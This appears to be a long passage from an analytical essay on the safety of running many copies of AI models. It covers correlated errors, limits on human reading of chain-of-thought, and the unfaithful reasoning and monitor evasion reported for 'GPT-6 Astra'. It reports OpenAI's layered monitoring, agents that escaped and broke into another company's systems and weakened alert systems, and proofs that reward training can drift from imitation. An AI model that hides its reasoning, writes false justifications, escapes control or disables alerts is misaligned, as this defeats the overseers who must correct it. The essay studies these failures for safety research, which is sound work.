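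*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates the overlap in errors that comes from difficult cases from the overlap that comes from using copies of one model. One of its tests measured how often three copies of a language model, observing a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, were all wrong about that teammate. A statistical model that used only the difficulty of each teammate and the language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The copies' errors overlapped even more than this. Mixing different models removed the extra overlap, but not the part that came from difficulty.

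A company could therefore replace some of its copies with other models, but different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

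Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs among their 38 models still shared more errors than expected. Tieman and Markou also measured how differently two models wrote by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together. The excess of shared errors was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not produce a similar reduction.

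Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each rank applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure doesn't measure error alone. But a good applicant whom one model misjudges has much less chance of a different judgment from another firm than if the rankings were unrelated.

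Shared errors also affect how one AI grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger rival 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the rival 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI reviewers will make increasingly similar mistakes as their human supervisors find it harder to check the work themselves.

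People also share training and blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. None of these studies directly compares a team of copies with a team of people doing the same review, but Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Copies of one imitator would probably share more errors than a human team would, but nobody knows how many more for the rare, serious failures that matter most.

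### When small departures from perfect imitation matter

The errors discussed so far have been unintentional. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) raises a more worrying possibility. It responds to Christiano's proposal to build a powerful system out of many limited agents. Each agent would work on a small part of a problem for perhaps a day, and together they would be cleverer than any one of them. Engineers would then train a new agent to imitate the whole group, combine many copies of that agent, and repeat.

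Yudkowsky agreed that exact imitation would avoid many of the usual dangers, and he thought a civilisation of Christianos could do nice things. But he doubted that anyone could build a machine that imitates a person exactly, because it would probably have to be much cleverer than that person. So he wanted to know how quickly the safety disappears as the imitation gets worse. He called an imitation with imperfection *D* a "D-imitation", and an imperfect imitation of a system made of D-imitations a "DD-imitation". Both would have to keep the goodness of the original people.

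In his view, the type of imperfection matters. If the imitator is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever, almost nothing is lost. If it merely passes for human in conversation, there is no protection against flaws that a human can't detect. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, as requested, but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else.

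Yudkowsky then considered a system whose agents send each other a quadrillion messages, in which a hostile imitator can corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them, or one in a million. The hostile imitator's training penalty, as described in the first section, is only about 0.000001 worse than an honest one's, which is far too small to notice. Comparing its predictions with real people would eventually expose it, but each comparison lowers the odds that it is honest by only one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against its being honest would take about seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky assumed that each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so the comparisons would take about 19,000 years of human thought.

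Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator. But he agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, and said his approach didn't depend on it. He thought a system becomes hostile only if something in it is searching for harmful results. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and have a more capable overseer inspect how each new agent works. The imperfect imitators would "mess up all over the place", which might make them incompetent, but being less clever would not make them hostile. He considered the inspection a hard and unsolved problem, and said that proof it was impossible would largely convince him that his plan was doomed.

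Christiano rightly distinguishes clumsy errors from hostile ones. If random slips corrupted a billion messages, most of them would be nonsense, and the agents receiving them could often ignore them. A hostile imitator would choose the messages that do the most damage. Yudkowsky's calculation therefore depends on a hostile imitator existing, which Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to prevent.

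Shared errors are harder to classify, because they are unintentional but all go in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 copies estimate the risk of a new chemical plant and the company takes the average. If each estimate is independently off by about 10%, the average will be off by about 0.1%. If all the copies also underestimate this sort of risk by 2%, the average will be 2% too low however many copies the company adds. Matolcsi suggests giving each copy slightly different filters to try to make errors like this vary between copies, but the filters can't change a belief that every copy has learned.

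### Testing and repairing all the copies at once

Copies have an advantage over people because engineers can test them far more. At the speeds in the example, the company's copies could make a billion trial decisions in about a week, which would take the original person 100,000 years. If *p* is one in a million, the trials should produce about 1,000 failures for engineers to study. If there are no failures, the company can be 95% confident that *p* is below three in a billion, which would mean fewer than 150 failures a year instead of 50,000.

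Engineers can also estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) take answers from a deliberately unsafe model that misbehaves often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the model under test is to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that failure rate, 500 ordinary samples from the model under test would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

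Across 50 billion decisions, failures much rarer than one in 10,000 still matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which take too much computation to estimate by ordinary sampling. Such estimates also apply only to the situations engineers chose to test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model.

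Christiano, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, suggested searching for failures more actively. Engineers could train the system in situations where the intended goal and other plausible goals lead to different actions, or where nobody appears to be watching. They could also use a system almost as clever as the one in training to think up harder cases. These cases are a better test than a billion routine decisions, as long as the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

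Somebody also has to notice the failures, and people can't read a billion trial decisions. Other copies would have to do most of the checking, and they would miss the 5% of failures that none of them can recognise. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an AI agent that misunderstands what a program should do and then writes tests that confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent that never sees the first one's work avoids some of this problem, but it may misread the instructions in the same way if it runs on the same model.

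Once someone finds a flaw, the similarity of the copies makes it easier to fix. A hospital that discovers a dangerous habit among its doctors has to retrain them one at a time, and some will return to it. A company can correct one set of parameters and install it everywhere. If it finds and fixes the cause of the 50,000 yearly failures within a week, only about 960 will have happened. Shared errors are the easiest to repair this way because one correction removes all of them. Fixing the circle calculation, for example, would have removed the error from many of the agents' programs. If the first failure is irreparable, this advantage helps only if the tests or forecasts reveal the flaw before the copies start work.

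A mistake in the correction also reaches every copy. The company can limit the damage by installing the new version in 1% of the copies first. Those copies make about 1.4 million decisions in a day. If the correction has raised the failure rate to one in 10,000, they would fail about 140 times that day, which should reveal the mistake. The other 99% would keep the old flaw for an extra day.

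## Whether readable reasoning still protects when people cannot read it all

A company can correct a flaw in every copy at once, but only after someone notices it. An overseer who sees only the finished work has to guess at the reasons behind it, and a deliberate falsification can look just like an honest mistake. The chain of thought may show which it was, because a copy that is about to falsify a record sometimes states its intention there first.

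### Why an imitator thinks in human words

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other people, so when a model reasons in writing, it tends to use words in their ordinary senses, and a person can follow it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI developers, explains why the text also tends to be informative. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore go through the text, much as someone doing long division on paper has to write down the remainders.

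Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think aloud from a tendency to do so. The need is more dependable, because a model could lose the tendency without becoming less capable.

A human-imitating AI reasons in English because it learned from people's writing, but its reasoning isn't necessarily honest. People often give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and the AI could pick up the same habit.

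Readable reasoning protects people only if the model writes out the reasoning that matters, the text reflects what drives the action, and someone reads it in time to step in. Running the model faster and in more copies mostly makes it harder to read the reasoning in time. One copy's chain of thought doesn't become less accurate because 100,000 other copies are writing theirs. The first two conditions depend more on how engineers build and train the model. For example, reward training may make the reasoning less human because it scores only the result.

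Even a reader with plenty of time can miss a problem spread across several copies. When the copies make small compromises that together produce a false record, each chain of thought may look reasonable, and none contains a plan to deceive.

### A reading budget

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second. In an hour they produce

1,000 × 50 × 3,600 = 180 million tokens.

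A person reading about 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so 9,000 people would have to be reading at any moment. Because the agents also run on nights and weekends, the company would need about 38,000 staff working 40-hour weeks to cover all 168 hours. If the agents spent half their time waiting for other software, it would need half as many.

Keeping up with even one agent at this speed takes nine readers. A company with one supervisor per agent would fall behind unless it slowed each agent to about six tokens a second.

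The company could instead read a random 1% of the episodes, with 90 readers on duty. If *k* episodes contain misbehaviour, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 95% for 300 episodes but only 1% for a single one. Sampling therefore works well against bad habits. A population that failed 50,000 times a year would put about ten failures a week in front of the readers, who could start looking for the cause, provided they recognised what they saw. It gives up nearly all protection against a rare failure that nobody can repair.

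Readers could also focus on dangerous actions, such as large payments, and make the agent wait for approval. This protects much better, but even a 1,000-token chain of thought takes three minutes to read, and the agent could have written another 9,000 tokens in that time. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

### What happened when AI doubled a company's output

Software companies have already run something like this experiment. A developer proposes a change to a program in a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. When an AI writes the code, reviewers read the code and not the AI's reasoning, but if they can't keep up with the code, they have little hope of reading the reasoning too.

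*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared each developer before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use.

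The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. It looks as if reviewers could not give careful attention to many more pull requests, and simply clicked to approve most of the extra ones.

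Yet the obvious signs of poor quality barely changed. Developers accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults before, at least some of these figures should have got worse.

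This is real evidence against alarm, but it comes from one company that was unusually well prepared for AI. The acceptance rate means less once reviewers become more lenient, and none of these measures would reveal an undiscovered security hole. Even if the failure rate stays steady, more output produces more failures. He et al. estimate that the number of changes per developer that undo earlier ones grew about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes.

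Public code shows some of the same decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 1,278 code collections from prominent AI developers and 857 from other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. For people running fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by someone else dropped below 30%, but it was already only about half in early 2024, before they had such agents.

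Reviewing AI's work properly may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers use AI to cope. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand changes, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The survey provides no evidence that AI reviewing solves the problem of volume.

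### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

More readers wouldn't help if the written reasoning were false or left out what mattered. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two ways researchers test for this. "Faithfulness" means that the reasoning accurately describes the model's internal computation. Nobody can observe that directly, so a second model reads the reasoning behind one answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. If the reasoning improves the prediction, it contained real information. To test "monitorability", which is closer to what an overseer needs, experimenters change something that alters the model's answer and check whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence.

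In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions for two reasoning models, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

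Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures. The 25% figure therefore probably underestimates how often the reasoning is honest. But an overseer checking whether a bribe influenced a decision needs the text to reveal the bribe, and steps shaped by the bribe may not reveal it.

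The results look better on broader tests. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues that found leading reasoning models fairly monitorable across a wide range of tasks. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models that were exploiting flaws in their training or sabotaging a task stated this in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". They also explain that a clean record doesn't prove good behaviour, because harmful reasoning may not appear in the text if the task is easy enough for the model to do without writing out its steps. They think the most severe harms will probably require long planning, but they expect this to become less true as people trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where one simple action can do great damage.

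Outsiders can't easily compare how faithfully different companies' models report their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI test in different ways. One outside group has evaluated 18 leading models with a single method, so the difficulty isn't purely technical.

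### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These results show how long the readability that models learn from human text can last once developers build on it, but not how a pure imitator would behave, because Astra is an assistant with a great deal of reward training.

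OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests. Astra performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it. The monitor sees the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both. Its score combines the share of real cases it catches with the share of innocent cases it clears:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

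A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but in a few tests Astra still gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the experimenters' change had influenced. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of the improvement was real, since Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them, but in one test Astra had hidden its violation less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

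Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if a task is too hard for it to do without writing, the reasoning it writes should still be readable.

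OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by asking it to alter that reasoning, for instance by avoiding a particular word. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time in long chains of thought, which the researchers found encouraging. By September, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. On the same measure, GPT-5.5 had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The March figure isn't directly comparable because control is harder in longer chains, but the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is for chains of the same length.

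A model that can disguise its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Astra's actions had become easier to judge without seeing its reasoning, so poor monitoring is less likely to explain the whole drop.

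Later OpenAI research gives a reason to doubt that imitation will keep reasoning readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before any reward training can also reason better without writing. Imitators are trained to predict human text, so better ones may have less need to write out their reasoning. Some changes in network design also improve reasoning without writing, while reward training and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

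Developers largely choose how to design their networks, and competitors may copy those choices. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" Transformer, which can reuse its layers to do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning.

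Running many copies of a model adds financial pressure to shorten its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research, as Inc. Russia summarises it, found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. A company running a few copies might accept the extra cost, but one running a million has a strong reason to cut unnecessary tokens, which would remove some of the evidence that readers depend on. Shorter reasoning isn't always less informative, though, as the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* indicates.

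Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three experimental models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdict as the reward, so it gives a model no direct incentive to fool one. Nobody has yet shown that it would restore monitorability in a model like Astra.

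### Models that read other models

Other models can read the 180 million tokens an hour that people can't. Before an incident in July 2026, OpenAI already used models to monitor some of its training runs and coding agents, and it considerably expanded this monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the resulting layered system. Lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious before the system alerts a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers didn't flag. This uses the sampling method again, to find problems the classifiers miss.

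When a model in training reached the internet without permission in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. For its most sensitive work, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In 30 minutes, an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 90,000 tokens, which a person would need four and a half hours to read.

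Machine readers also create work for people. Suppose the company divides the 1,000 agents' output into episodes of 20,000 tokens, or 9,000 episodes an hour, and a machine flags 1% of the innocent ones. That makes about 90 false alarms an hour. Each takes a person an hour to read, so the company needs as many readers as it did for the 1% sample. If one episode in 10,000 is bad and the machine catches 80% of those, only about one alarm in 125 is real. Readers might well start silently approving episodes, like the reviewers at the software company. A second machine can dismiss most of the false alarms before people read them, but it will also dismiss some real ones.

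Reading the reasoning can even make a machine monitor worse at catching violations. In one simulated security test by AISI, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation, so the result doesn't establish a general failure rate. A plausible written excuse may have led the monitor to miss actions it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

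In other experiments, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. An operator could therefore have one model judge the actions alone and another judge the actions and reasoning together, and investigate whenever either flags a problem. A convincing excuse in the reasoning would then not outweigh the evidence of a bad action, though there would be more false alarms.

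### Records that nobody reads at the time

Readable reasoning may be worth keeping even if nobody reads most of it. Nobody listens to an airliner's cockpit recorder during the flight, but investigators who listen after a crash can make later flights safer. Storing the agents' records, at least, would be easy. At about four bytes per token, 180 million tokens an hour come to about 17 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory stick.

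Because the reasoning is recorded in words, people can also search it. An investigator who finds one copy using an odd excuse to skip a safety check can search every other copy's records for that excuse the same day.

OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. In September 2026, OpenAI also began publishing reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, starting with six cases, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. These reports let people outside the company learn from its failures. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, adds a legal reason for keeping AI open to scrutiny,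 since it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an AI that nobody can monitor.

Old records can also test new monitors. In July, during an evaluation run without OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors, agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later replayed their activity through new monitors, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody independent has published a check of this result. OpenAI also knew what had happened when it ran the replay, so the next incident will be a harder test.

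When a harm is repairable, a record read a week late can still prevent most of the damage that would have followed, but it can't undo the release of a virus. An investigator also relies on what the model wrote as much as a live monitor does, and extra time won't supply missing reasoning or correct false reasoning. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI, even with its own records to study, admitted in October 2026 that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had weakened an internal alert system.

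## What competition and reward training do to human-likeness

A company that trims its models' reasoning to save money removes evidence that overseers need, even if nobody there wants a less honest model. Competition can also make a system less human-like without anyone intending it, by affecting which copies operators keep running, how developers train them, and how closely users watch them.

### Selection among copies

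Operators could greatly change a population of minds just by choosing which ones to copy, without altering any of them. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of emulations in which copying is cheap and regulation is light. Each emulation starts with the original person's exact memories and habits, and engineers can make only minor adjustments to it. Employers who need more workers can copy existing ones, so they keep copying until a worker earns little more than it costs to run. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times that cost once engineers had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments.

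Short-lived copies would do most of the work. A worker would copy itself at the start of the day, and the copy would end or retire by the evening. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though what the copy learned is lost. Hanson expects emulations to think of such an ending as forgetting part of a day, not as death.

Hanson expects most wages in such an economy to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He expects the copies to be more conscientious, agreeable and religious than people are now, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. Most would also have lived at least 50 subjective years, and he associates age with less lying and crime.

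That list is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants human-like values to survive. But Hanson also expects emulations to behave like people who are good at getting and keeping power today, which includes flattering their bosses more and criticising them less. That would make emulations less likely to refuse unethical orders, because a worker who won't falsify a bridge's safety records is also defying a boss.

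Selection this strong can change a trait that is only weakly correlated with productivity. Suppose an operator ranked all eight billion people by productivity and copied the top 1,000. If productivity follows a bell curve, they would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. If willingness to refuse a bad order correlates with productivity at only −0.2, they would average about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean on that trait, below about 86% of humanity. Real traits may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, but the workforce could still become unusually obedient even if no operator intended it.

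However, Hanson also predicts that emulations would agree to enter occasional simulations that they couldn't tell from reality, so any emulation in a strange situation would suspect a test. He thinks this would make them especially loyal to their employers in such situations, where the human record gives the least guidance. The value of that loyalty would depend on the employer.

Whether sincere kindness survives depends partly on how easily others can spot a fake. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader argued that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly in the long run, because people read one another well and it is hard to keep up two stories. On this view, evolution favoured people who really care, and developers could put AIs under similar pressure with better tools for catching fakes. Byrnes replied that keeping up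 two stories is easy, since people switch effortlessly between thinking about a television drama's plot and its actors. He thinks most people find lying emotionally tiring because they aren't sociopaths, and that a superintelligent AI could work out what its observers hoped to see. The reader's argument seems stronger for copies of one ordinary person, who know each other's habits well, than for a mind much cleverer than its judges.

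Hanson's emulations stay recognisably human largely because he assumes that nobody can redesign them. Developers can redesign a language model whenever they like.

### How the tie to the imitator gives way

Developers usually improve a human imitator through reward training. They add a penalty for straying from the original imitator, which they expect to keep the result close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail even when the original imitator is an ideal predictor, because even an ideal predictor can't rule out some actions that a human would never take.

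Suppose the demonstrators would never take a certain action. The imitator can't be sure of this from a finite record, so it gives the action a probability of one in 1,000. This is an excellent prediction and adds only about 0.001 to the imitator's training penalty. But an agent that takes the action once in 1,000 times matches the imitator perfectly, so it receives no penalty for straying, even though its distance from the demonstrators by the same measure is infinite. If the action brings enough reward to outweigh a penalty of −log(0.001), or about 6.9, the agent can take it every time.

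The theorem shows that the penalty for a lasting departure can be small. As in Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators, each extra bit in a rule's description halves the rule's starting weight.

1. Every rule that the imitator considers has a twin. The twin behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on it collects nearly as much reward as possible.
2. The twin's description is longer only by the bits needed to specify the event, the reward and a search for actions that earn it. Suppose these come to 40 bits.
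3. Because the event has never happened, each rule and its twin have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of data can have separated them. Together, the twins keep about a trillionth of the total weight.
4. When the event happens, the agent can act as the twins would. The imitator gives that behaviour a probability of at least about one in a trillion, so the agent's total penalty for the rest of its life is at most −log(2⁻⁴⁰), or about 28.

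A pure imitator would follow the twins about once in a trillion such occasions, so the same arithmetic supports Cohen and Hutter's confidence in pure imitators. But a reward-trained agent searches for whatever behaviour raises its reward, and behaviour with odds of a trillion to one against it adds only 28 to the agent's penalty. Averaged over a million actions, that is 0.000028 per action, too little for a developer who watches the average to notice.

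Collecting more human data hardly helps, because the agent needs an event that is both new and simple to describe, and such events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over time, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They note that developers of self-driving cars constantly encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets. A large population of fast copies would encounter new events sooner.

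The proof concerns an imitator that weighs every possible program, which no real machine can do. It shows only that some policy earns high reward with a small penalty for departing from the imitator, and training might not find that policy. The result is frightening mainly if earning nearly all the reward requires something drastic, such as seizing control of the process that assigns it.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, with Mixtral itself playing the student. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the researchers capped the agent's total penalty for the conversation at either 10 or 20.

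With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on its first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying quiet added almost nothing to the penalty. With a cap of 10, the agent did the same, less successfully. A cap of 10 allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

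When a third language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to that of the agent with a cap of 20 about 89% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small allowance to leave human-like behaviour and never return. However, a teacher going silent is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, an assumption the theorem relies on.

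### A stricter tie and its price

Developers usually aim for the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do", which Cohen and colleagues would replace with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They would penalize the agent for departing from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would, as long as the true human policy is among its heavily weighted candidates. An agent that keeps its penalty relative to the imitator below some limit therefore also keeps its penalty relative to the demonstrators below that limit. Any action the demonstrators would never take carries an infinite penalty.

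Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the exact method because it would take far too much computation and nobody knows how to approximate it well. Running several different networks side by side might come close, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. The agent also has to stop and ask for help when the candidate models disagree too much, and its tie to human imitation could keep it from reaching the highest levels of ability. A developer in a close race would give up speed and performance to protect against a failure its customers have never seen.

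### What reward training adds

A developer has less reason to take that risk if reward training doesn't improve models much. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitation, and he cites several papers in support. The papers study models trained with rewards for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, reward-trained models did better than the models they came from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each problem, an original model solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version.

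These results are consistent with each other. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reward training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model much more useful without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't already solve.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gets similar results without reward training by sampling answers from the original model in a way that strongly favours its most probable ones. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues let an original model write and used signals from its reward-trained version to steer it towards steps such as checking a result or backtracking. Steering only about 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two models. For models trained on a stronger model's worked answers instead of rewards,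 the same method closed only 11%. Reward training therefore seems mainly to teach a model when to use skills it already has.

Other experiments have found larger effects. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 42% in a controlled setting, even when the model had 128 attempts at each problem. The gains appeared only when earlier training left room for improvement and the tasks were slightly too hard for the model.

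In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary reward training often stalls before that point. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. They gave models a few worked answers from a teacher for problems near this limit, followed by more reward training, and repeated the process three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain came from imitation, because the models began by imitating the teacher.

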